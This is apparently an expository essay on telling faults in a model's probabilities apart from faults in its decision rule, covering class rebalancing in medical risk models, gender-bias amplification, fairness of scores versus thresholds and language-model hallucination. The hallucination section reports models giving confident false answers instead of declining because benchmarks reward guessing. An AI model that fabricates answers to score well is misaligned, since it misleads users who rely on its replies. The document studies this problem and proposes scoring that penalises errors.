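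One could also describe this as a wrong utility, since returning the mode is optimal if only an exact diagnosis counts. But a hospital can correct a wrong utility by changing a number, whereas this fault requires the program to pass on more of the distribution. No threshold will help a doctor who receives only the word "viral", because the doctor can't tell whether the other 0.6 of the probability belongs to infections that need an antibiotic.

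### Rare outcomes and rebalanced data

If 1% of patients have a disease, a classifier can be right 99% of the time by calling everyone healthy. Many researchers treat this as a problem with the data, which they call class imbalance, and change the training set until both classes are equally common. They may discard random cases from the larger class (random undersampling), duplicate random cases from the smaller one (random oversampling), or create new cases in the smaller class by interpolating between similar ones (SMOTE).

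If a share π of patients have the disease and a model fits its training data perfectly, equalising the classes by either of the two random methods multiplies every patient's predicted odds of disease by (1 − π)/π. For π = 1% the factor is 99, so a patient with a true risk of 1% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 10% gets about 92%. A threshold of 0.5 on these new predictions selects the patients whose true risk is above 1%, the same patients that a threshold of 0.01 would select on the original model.

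Rebalancing changes the decisions by distorting the probabilities. It also introduces a cost ratio of 99 to 1, which is based on how rare the disease is, not how serious it is.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested both remedies on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, about 20% of which were malignant. They trained logistic regression models on four-fifths of the women, using age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on it. At a threshold of 0.5, the standard model trained on the original data detected 31% of the cancers in the remaining women and cleared 96% of the benign tumours. Rebalancing the data had much the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.192 (the share of cancers in the training data). Both approaches detected 69% to 75% of the cancers and cleared 74% to 78% of the benign tumours.

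Rebalancing did not improve the ranking of patients. With or without it, a randomly chosen woman with cancer had a 79% to 80% chance of receiving a higher probability than one without cancer. But rebalancing made the probabilities much too high.

They then simulated 24 scenarios, varying the size of the training set, the number of predictors and the share of patients with the event, and ran each scenario 2,000 times. The overestimates, which they measured on the scale of log-odds, were about as large as the odds calculation predicts:

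| Share of patients with the event | Predicted overestimate, ln((1 − π)/π) | Median overestimate after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.7 or more |
| 10% | 2.20 | 2.1 or more |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4.5 or more |

Models trained on the original data were off by at most 0.05. Subtracting the excess from the rebalanced models' log-odds corrected the average, but this left little reason to rebalance.

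The distortion matters most to someone who wants a different threshold. For a threshold t and N patients, van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the net benefit,

(true positives − t/(1 − t) × false positives) / N,

which counts each false alarm at the cost that t implies. Treating nobody scores zero. The rebalanced cancer models scored below zero at thresholds of 0.3 and above, so a clinic using them there would have done better to treat no one. The experiment doesn't show that 0.192 is the right threshold for ovarian cancer, however. That would require the costs, and the prevalence is no substitute for them.

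Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the work to other kinds of model in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They combined six learning algorithms with four ways of rebalancing and a control, which made 30 models, and trained each on 2,000 simulated datasets in each of 18 scenarios. They measured calibration and ranking, and did not compare rebalancing with a moved threshold. When 2% of patients had the event, logistic regression had a Brier loss of 0.02 on the original data and between 0.15 and 0.19 after rebalancing. (The 0.02 is less impressive than it looks, since giving everyone a risk of zero would also score 0.02.)

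Every rebalanced model overestimated the risk of death within 90 days among 34,098 intensive-care patients. There were exceptions in the simulations. Random forests trained on oversampled data often stayed well calibrated, and when events were very rare, rebalancing improved the ranking by random forests and support vector machines, another common kind of classifier. Moving a threshold can't improve the ranking, because it never changes the order of the patients.

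Rebalancing rarely improved ranking on real medical data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing raised the Brier loss by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. For undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of the people in one dataset, undersampling raised one model's Brier loss from 0.027 to 0.184 and left its ranking score at 0.83. Ranking improved noticeably only for a model of low blood sugar in intensive care, whose score rose from 0.88 to 0.91 while its Brier loss rose from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold instead, although they did not test that themselves.

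### How the likelier label takes everything

Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 pictures of people cooking, 66 of which show women. It correctly gives "woman" a probability of 0.66 for each picture. A rule that always picks the more likely label then classifies all 100 people as women.

As with the biased coin, this rule gets more labels right than random draws from the same probabilities would, 66 compared with about 55. The exaggeration is therefore not a problem for someone who wants as many correct labels as possible. But counting the labels to find out who cooks gives a badly wrong answer, and anyone who wants to know that should add up the probabilities instead.

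*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports this pattern in real predictions. The study used about 60,000 photographs of 212 activities and a model that names the activity and the people and objects involved. Women made up 66% of the cooks in the training data and 84% in the model's predictions for new photographs. Averaged over all activities, the predictions exaggerated the training data's gender skew by 5.0 percentage points. On a second task, labelling the objects in photographs, they exaggerated it by 3.6 points.

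A model with perfect probabilities could have produced almost the same result for cooking. If the person's gender were obvious in half of the photographs and impossible to see in the rest, choosing the likelier label would give 83% women, with 33% coming from the first half and 50% from the second, where everyone would be labelled a woman. We therefore can't tell from the 84% whether the model had learnt the wrong frequencies.

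Zhao and colleagues fixed part of the problem without retraining the model. They adjusted the scores of the candidate labels until the share of men in each activity came close to the share in the training data. On the test photographs, this cut the average exaggeration from 4.2 to 2.5 points and lowered accuracy only from 24.14% to 24.01%.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) separated the two possible sources. For the same activities, they measured the skew once by counting top predictions and once by adding up the model's probabilities. They then replaced the model's distribution with the closest one, by KL divergence, that kept the gender shares near those of the training data, and measured again. The figures are average exaggerations in percentage points:

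| | Sum of probabilities | Top predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Corrected distribution | −0.5 | 6.7 |

About a third of the exaggeration was already in the probabilities, which maximum likelihood training should have prevented. Jia and colleagues suspected overfitting, because the distributions became more sharply peaked as the model overfitted. Most of the rest remained after the correction, and they attributed it to the need to pick a single label. But the rule would have exaggerated less if the model had recognised people better, and only about 23% of its predictions were right.

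Some exaggeration of the more common class is unavoidable if accuracy is the goal. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives how often the most accurate possible classifier picks the more common class when the measurements in both classes follow bell curves. Suppose that class makes up 75% of the cases, and the averages of the two classes are half a standard deviation apart. By the paper's formula, the classifier picks the more common class about 99% of the time, and changing that rate makes it less accurate.

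They also found that training can make a model predict one class too often even when the classes are equally common. With too little data, the usual training procedure gives too much weight to weakly informative features, which skews the predictions if more of those features point towards one class. Removing some of them reduced the skew without loss of accuracy. This is a fault in the learnt model, and changing the threshold would only hide the fault without correcting it.

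The size of these effects depends partly on how one measures them. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) objected that Zhao and colleagues' measure mixes different kinds of amplification and doesn't account for how common each group is. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used Wang and Russakovsky's improved measure in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They created an artificial bias by inverting the colours of a larger share of images in one class than in the other. Their program always took the top label, so differences in amplification had to come from the models. Amplification occurred mainly when the inversion was easier to recognise than the class. Models with very small or very large capacity amplified the bias more than those in between.

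*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) examined six "decision models", language models sold specifically for making choices, which pick from a list of options and report a probability for each. When asked to guess who had written a child's phrase that contained no clue to gender, one model gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but 89% of its top answers that named one of the two were "girl".

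The makers advise acting only on answers above a certain confidence, but this filter sometimes increased the skew toward stereotypes. On questions where a stereotype fits one person but the text gives no evidence for choosing anyone, 76% of one model's answers that named a person were stereotyped before the filter and 85% after it. For a second model, the share rose from 81% to 100%, though only 16 of its 43 answers passed the filter. For a third, it fell from 72% to 67%.

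A small preference need not change many decisions. Havinga found that, in the same models, swapping a man for a woman in otherwise identical questions about matters such as loans and visas changed between 1% and 3.5% of the top answers. A shift of a point or two changes a decision only if the probability was already close to the threshold.

### When variety is wanted

Identical patients should usually get the same treatment, but a hundred stories about a manager should not all have the same protagonist. If they do, the fault lies in the whole set rather than in any single story, so a utility that scores outputs one at a time can't express it.

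The earlier result that one random draw never has a higher expected utility than the best candidate does not extend to goals for a whole set of outputs. Suppose a publisher wants about 66 of 100 stories to have female protagonists, and the model gives a female protagonist a probability of 0.66. Random draws will usually produce between 56 and 76 stories with female protagonists, while always choosing the more likely gender will produce 100.

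*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the share of women that language models predicted in 14 American occupations with the real share, and found that the models, when used repeatedly, tended to exaggerate the existing skew. A skew in repeated outputs can come from the model's probabilities or from the way a program draws from them, and a further measurement is needed to tell which.

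Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) made that measurement in *Who Gets Unmasked?* for diffusion language models, which fill in a page of blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. One of these models, LLaDA, put 66% of its probability on a female protagonist in stories about a manager, but only 21% of the stories generated with its default sampling program had one.

At each step, the program draws a word for every blank, keeps the draws with the highest probabilities and blanks out the others again. Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4. If the program draws "she", it is more likely to blank the word out again than if it had drawn "he", because "she" has a lower probability. Che and colleagues estimated that this multiplies the odds of the more likely word by about 2.3, which would reduce the chance of "she" from 40% to 22%.

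That can't be the whole explanation for the managers, because the more likely gender there was female. The order of writing also mattered. The program first fills in the words it is most confident about, and these tended to create a context that suited a man before any pronoun appeared. To check this, Che and colleagues took prompts for which the model was evenly balanced and had a second program finish half-written stories in random order. The protagonist was male in 69% of the stories begun in order of confidence, compared with 49% of those begun in random order.

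Their remedy is to draw the protagonist's pronoun first, using the model's probabilities or any other proportions the user wants, and then generate the rest of the text to match. With a target of half men and half women, the result was within 1.4 points of that target. The model did not change, so the sampling program caused the reversal. Whether 66% is a good share of female managers is a separate question about the model or the user's aims.

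A decision rule that exaggerates the majority doesn't explain every skew. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that ten language models wrote far more female characters than American labour statistics suggest. In 35 of 106 occupations, at least 80% of the stories featured women, while only five occupations had at least 80% men. A rule that only exaggerated the real majority would have made the mostly male occupations more male.

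### Unfair scores and unfair thresholds

Complaints that an algorithm is unfair can also be about either its probabilities or how they are used. Beigang (2022) argues in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* that it is a mistake to look for a single formal criterion for whether an algorithmic decision is fair. He divides the problem in two because predictions are meant to be accurate, while decisions are meant to distribute some good in the most useful way.

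Suppose a hospital offers follow-up care to patients whose risk of relapse is above 1/21, on the same costs as before: 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. A patient from a remote district has a score of 4% and gets no follow-up. If the score and the costs are right, the refusal is right too, because the expected loss is 0.80 without follow-up and 0.96 with it. The patient could object in two ways:

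| Objection | True risk | Cost of a miss | Expected loss without follow-up | Expected loss with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is too low | 8% | 20 | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| The threshold is too high | 4% | 40 | 1.60 | 0.96 |

The patient needs evidence about relapse rates to object to the score. If 8% of the district's patients with a score of 4% relapse, while the score is accurate elsewhere, the model is miscalibrated for the district. The hospital should correct the probabilities and can leave the threshold unchanged.

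The patient can accept the 4% and still object to the threshold. They could argue that a missed relapse does twice as much harm in the district because ambulances take so long to get there. A miss would then count as 40 times as harmful as a false alarm, so the threshold for these patients would be 1/41, or about 2.4%. More data on relapses wouldn't settle this, since the dispute is over how much harm a miss does and whether the hospital may treat districts differently.

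The hospital could also satisfy the second patient by raising the district's scores to 8%, but that would repeat the mistake of rebalancing. A doctor who later used the score to decide whether to prescribe a risky drug, where distance from the hospital doesn't matter, would be relying on a false number.

One objection to Beigang's division is that we can demand more of a prediction than accuracy. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues that predictive models are subject to a kind of justice distinct from that of the decisions people make with them. Suppose the developers collected detailed records in the city but hardly any in the district, so the model gives every district patient the district's average risk of 4%. The score is calibrated for both groups, but nobody in the district gets follow-up, including patients whose risk a better model would have put at 20%.

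If a hospital's model has poor records for a district and gives all its patients nearly the same low probability, the fault is in the probabilities rather than the threshold. Lowering the threshold would send the whole district to follow-up, including patients who don't need it. A proper score would reveal that the probabilities contain little information about these patients, but it can't determine how much the hospital ought to spend on better records for them, or whether it was wrong to use the model before it had any. Those are moral questions about the prediction itself, so separating prediction from decision doesn't separate questions of accuracy from questions of justice as neatly as the different aims of the two stages suggest.

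## When a language model answers falsely instead of declining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and a month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

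Both kinds of criticism apply to these answers. The distribution is at fault because it gave the correct date too little probability. The decision rule is also at fault for naming a date instead of declining, since three different answers in three attempts suggest that no date was very probable. A model that gives each of the 365 dates the same probability is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities are no more informative than always stating the base rate. No decision rule can recover the correct date from such a distribution, so a better rule would decline to name one.

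"I don't know" is a string with a probability under the model, unlike a hospital's decision not to treat. A base model learns how often writers use those words, which has little to do with how often the model lacks the answer. Suppose writers decline to give a birthday 10% of the time, and the model has no information about a person. It assigns "I don't know" a probability of 0.10 and each date about 0.0025. A random draw will then be a wrong date almost 90% of the time. MAP decoding will return "I don't know", which is forty times as probable as any one date. If the day comes first, about a third of all dates begin with a 1, so that digit has a probability of about 0.30 and greedy search will choose it and name a date.

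### Why base models get facts wrong

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two parts, one about training on text and one about grading. In the first, they show that a base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

They divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and compare producing text with a classification task. In this task, half of the examples are real training text and the other half are errors drawn at random from E, and a program must label each one as valid or not. Any language model can do this if the program accepts an output whenever its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

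error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the total probability the model gives to E. The miscalibration term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all outputs above the cut-off and the total probability the true distribution gives them.

Suppose one person's birthday never appears in the training text and, for simplicity, "I don't know" is not an allowed answer. There is one valid date and 364 errors. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the program rejects them all. The program is wrong about all the valid examples, which make up half the test, and δ is zero. By the theorem, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

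The proof treats the outputs above and below the cut-off separately. An error above the cut-off has a model probability of more than 1/|E| but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The program's other mistakes are valid outputs below the cut-off. If δ is zero, the model puts as much total probability below the cut-off as the true distribution does. The valid outputs there have a total model probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

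A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem only because the model is badly miscalibrated. If writers answer 90% of the time, its δ is 0.9. Ordinary training works against such a model, because whenever δ is above zero, multiplying the probabilities of all outputs above the cut-off by a suitable factor and rescaling would reduce the logarithmic loss.

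For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how many of them the training text mentions only once. This reasoning is based on an estimator that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The chance that the next mention will concern someone new is then about 20%. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not cover questions or the option to decline.

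The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of one-off mentions, K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2, K = 364 and δ = 0, a billion examples guarantee an error rate of about 19%, but a million guarantee only about 8%.

Unlike an empty translation, which can be the mode of a perfect model, a false birthday is evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong. If the training text is free of errors, the true distribution gives every false birthday a probability of zero, so a perfect model could not produce one under any of the rules discussed so far. Even so, no training method could have supplied the missing date.

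Language models get more than one-off facts wrong. They have often invented references to books and articles, even though these usually get many mentions. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Some models also can't represent the pattern they need. An older kind of model that sees only the previous two words can't tell "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

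### Why guessing wins under the usual grading

The second part of the explanation concerns later training, when developers could teach a model to decline. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average and declining earns zero, so even an unlikely guess is worth making. Guessing 1,000 unknown birthdays would earn almost three points on average.

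Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. A made-up answer may therefore still score higher than an honest refusal.

The effect appears in two OpenAI models tested in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran each model on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, once with the plain questions and once with an instruction to make its best guess.

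| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has the higher accuracy even though more than three-quarters of its replies are false. With it, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The two models evidently have about the same amount of knowledge, and the large difference between the first two rows comes from the decision to answer. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered an extra 61.7% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

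### Setting a threshold with a penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants the model to have before it answers. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore better than declining exactly when p is greater than t. This is the same threshold as in the treatment decision, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm.

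For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 60% the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should decline. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. The new suggestion is to state the penalty in the question. The right value of t depends on the use, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. If the examiner keeps t secret, a model that often declines and one that rarely declines can each score higher under some value of t, whereas a model that is given t can adjust to it.

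In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether such scoring would favour a simple remedy for hallucination. The program asks a model the same question twice, has the model judge whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. Each cell below gives the average score without the remedy, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
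|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The remedy lowers accuracy for all four models, so a developer who wanted a higher leaderboard rank would leave it out. The middle column shows that a penalty is enough to reverse this incentive, even if the model isn't told about it. Telling the models about the penalty also raised all their scores without the remedy, which suggests that they responded to the stakes.

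Kalai and colleagues also report that the remedy slightly improved accuracy when the model was told that errors carried no penalty. But this was a different remedy, because the program picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.

With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score doesn't show whether a model overestimated its chances of being right or failed to apply the stated threshold.

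### Objections to the explanation

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues, against some writers, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" for any other is of little use as a language model, but it never hallucinates. The theorem doesn't contradict the paper's claim, since it applies to calibrated base models.

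Kalai and colleagues argue against the hope that web search and larger models will solve the problem by making answers more accurate. They say that some questions have no findable answer, and that the usual grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concedes more to the objection that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model can follow a stated threshold of 0.75 perfectly and still have no good way to choose one for a user who just asks a question. The paper also admits that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful answer about Kalai's birthday, but many benchmarks would give it no credit.

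The claim about incentives also lacks a direct test. The experiment shows which version of a program would win under each scoring rule, but Kalai and colleagues did not train any models under the new rule, so we do not yet know how much hallucination would fall if the leaderboards changed.

### What a guessing rate measures

One widely used leaderboard has already moved in this direction. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of 3,000 factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate", as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

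wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

The rates below, from autumn 2026, are the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. The effort setting controls how much computation a model uses before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
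| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Artificial Analysis published the first figure in November, in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", and the other three in late October, in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...".

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model has more knowledge. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. If R is the share of right answers and h is the hallucination rate, the net score as a fraction is R − h(1 − R), which we can solve for R. Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus 5.5 gets about 65% right and 17% wrong, so Opus 5.5 has more knowledge but also guesses more.

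Whether Carbon or Opus 5.5 is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would average about 0.45 points per question and Opus 5.5 about 0.13. Opus 5.5 would be ahead if the penalty were less than about half a point.

A model could get a rate of zero by declining everything. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 67% of answers right.

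The rate can rise because a model has learnt something. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 25% (10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right). If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 50% (10 of 20), although it makes no more errors than before.

Not every wrong answer comes from a guess. If a model answers 1,000 questions with a well-founded confidence of 90%, about 100 of the answers will be wrong. If it declines no questions, its hallucination rate will be 100%, even though every answer was worth giving at a threshold of t = 0.75.

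Invented questions avoid part of this problem because they have no right answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up names of microbes and allowed them to reply "NA" for unknown species. The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The smaller gpt-5-nano declined more often (99.5%) than gpt-5 (97.5%). Declining still depends partly on knowledge, because identifying a name as probably false takes some familiarity with real species.

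Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the firm's overall ranking, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. How likely a guess must be to be right before it raises the expected score therefore depends on the model's other answers. For a model that gets half the questions right and a quarter wrong, and declines the rest, one more guess must be more than about two-thirds likely to be right. This threshold is far above the usual one of zero, but nothing in the question indicates it.

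### Answers that appear only in the inner layers

So far, "not knowing" has meant that the right answer has too little probability in the output. The network may still contain some information about that answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, and only the last list yields the probabilities. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for right answers in the middle layers when the output was wrong.

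They gave eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 factual questions each. They counted a failure when the first token of the right answer was not the model's top choice among tokens containing a letter or digit. They then tried to decode that token from the middle layers, and counted it as readable if it scored higher than up to eight decoys, all answers to other questions of the same type.

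The simplest method applies the model's own final calculation to a middle layer. This made the right token readable in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model. A trained decoder found it in 27% to 31%. When Ruscio and Thompson trained the same decoder on random labels, it still picked out the right token in 10% to 15% of failures, roughly what chance would give with eight decoys. The effect is therefore real but moderate. The three methods they used often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of them.

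In a second experiment, the researchers raised the final layer's support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. That token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of all failures, but only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct. The readable failures were no easier to repair than the others. The edit requires the experimenter to know the right answer, so it can't be used as a remedy.

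Rewording questions gave more direct evidence that the network could produce some of the missing answers. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. When they copied activations from the successful run into a late layer of the failed run, the correct token became the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. Activations copied from a different question had this effect in at most 12% of cases.

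These failures count as faults in the distribution. The model distribution consists of the probabilities that leave the last layer, and there a wrong token had a higher probability than the right one. But the cause may differ from that of the missing birthdays, because the training text may well have contained the fact. Training fits the last layers together with all the others, and they contain no separate utility that a user could change, which is a reason not to call them a decision stage that wastes good evidence. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a readable answer as something the model believes. They did not test whether the models should have declined, which depends on how probable the wrong answers were.

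## How to find out which of the two is at fault

A critic can locate a fault by replacing either the model's probabilities or the decision rule with something better, keeping the other as it is, and seeing how much the output improves. In the toy example with five possible translations, suppose that human translators leave the sentence untranslated only 1% of the time, so the model's 0.30 for the empty string is far too high, but that the other four probabilities are in the right proportions. The table shows what each combination of probabilities and rule returns, and the output's expected utility under the true probabilities.

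| | MAP decoding | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.010 (empty string) | 0.673 ("the mode is not adequate") |
| True probabilities | 0.518 ("the fashion isn't fitting") | 0.673 ("the mode is not adequate") |

A system that uses MAP decoding on the model's probabilities returns a blank line. Changing the decision rule recovers all of the lost utility, and correcting the probabilities recovers most of it. A critic who tried only one of these repairs would probably blame only the part they had changed.

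### Three replacements

Changing the rule is usually the easiest test, because it doesn't require retraining the model. If the outputs improve, the distribution contained better outputs than the old rule found, but the distribution may still be wrong. In the table, MBR decoding returns the best output even though the model makes the empty string thirty times too probable. If the outputs don't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because the new rule may be no better than the old one, its utility function may be poor, or the distribution may contain no good outputs.

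Testing the rule on the true distribution requires a simulation. A researcher can treat an existing model's distribution as the true one, as LeBrun and colleagues did with GPT-2, train a second model on samples from it, and apply the same rule to both. If the rule returns bad outputs even from the true distribution, better training won't help, which is the perfect-model argument again. If it works on the true distribution and fails on the learnt one, the second model's errors are causing the failure. The rule may still be at fault too, because another rule might have coped with the same errors, as MBR decoding does in the table. The result also may not hold for real text.

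*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes a simple, separate test for the search within a rule, called the Optimization Verification test. It compares the system's output with one that people judge better. If the system's own criterion also scores the better output higher, the search missed it and needs work. Otherwise the scoring function is at fault. By this test, the search was at fault in the "bom dia" example, where greedy search missed the more probable "morning", and the scoring was at fault in the Portuguese example, where the empty string was more probable than any real translation.

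The output used for comparison only has to be better than the program's, not the best possible. Ng applies the test to a program that lands a helicopter with its engine off, comparing its flight with a better one by a human pilot. If the reward function scores the pilot's flight higher than the program's, the learning algorithm has failed to find a good enough flight. If not, the reward function is wrong.

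But Ng's test has only two outcomes, and the second has the same ambiguity as the old term "model error". An engineer who followed the test in the Portuguese example might retrain the model when changing the criterion would have been enough.

Exact search can't show whether the distribution or the criterion is at fault either, but Stahlberg and Byrne also ran more informative searches at a fixed length. On the test sentences for which the search finished in time, the most probable translation of the same length as the human one scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Removing search errors therefore didn't lower the score when the length was right, and most of the harm from exact search came from comparing probabilities across lengths.

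If no better component exists, people can stand in for one. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a program that captions photographs in three steps. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model writes 500 captions from those words without seeing the picture, and a reranker picks one. Online workers corrected the output of one step, and the program ran any remaining steps on the corrected output. The system improved by 18% when workers corrected the detector's output, by 3% when they corrected the language model's, and by 27% when they corrected the reranker's.

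The reranker acts as a decision rule here. The designers had wrongly assumed that the detector was the better place to start. The 3% may understate the language model's faults, because the workers could only delete its bad captions, not write better ones.

### Dividing up the shortfall

The same idea gives an exact account of how much utility each part loses. Let p be the true distribution, q the model distribution and u(a, y) a utility between 0 and 1. The true expected utility of an output a is

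U_p(a) = Σ_y p(y) · u(a, y),

and U_q(a) is the same sum with the model's probabilities. Let a_p be the output with the highest expected utility under p, a_q the one with the highest under q, and a the output that the system actually returns. Then

U_p(a_p) − U_p(a) = [U_p(a_p) − U_p(a_q)] + [U_p(a_q) − U_p(a)].

The left side is the total shortfall. The first bracket is the distribution loss, the utility lost by acting optimally on q instead of p. The second is the rule loss, the utility lost by not acting optimally on q. The equation always holds because U_p(a_q) cancels.

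The distribution loss can't be negative, since nothing beats a_p under p. It also has an upper limit, which depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions,

TV = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|.

This is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn q into p. For any output a,

U_p(a) − U_q(a) = Σ_y (p(y) − q(y)) · u(a, y) ≤ TV.

The reason is that only outcomes with p(y) > q(y) can add to the sum. Their differences total TV, and multiplying them by a utility of at most 1 can't increase that. The same argument with p and q exchanged shows that U_q(a) − U_p(a) is at most TV too. Therefore

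U_p(a_p) ≤ U_q(a_p) + TV ≤ U_q(a_q) + TV ≤ U_p(a_q) + 2 TV.

The middle step holds because a_q is the best output under q. Subtracting U_p(a_q) from both ends shows that the distribution loss is at most 2 TV.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same two steps for agents with a slightly wrong picture of their environment. Their argument also covers agents with a wrong utility function. If the function is never off by more than ε, an agent that acts optimally on it loses at most 2ε of true utility per decision.

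The limit could not be much lower. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.60, the model gives 0.49, and a correct guess is worth 1. Someone who acts on the model guesses "dry" and is right 40% of the time, while guessing "rain" would be right 60% of the time. The actual loss is therefore 0.20. The distance between the two probabilities is 0.11, so the limit is twice that, or 0.22.

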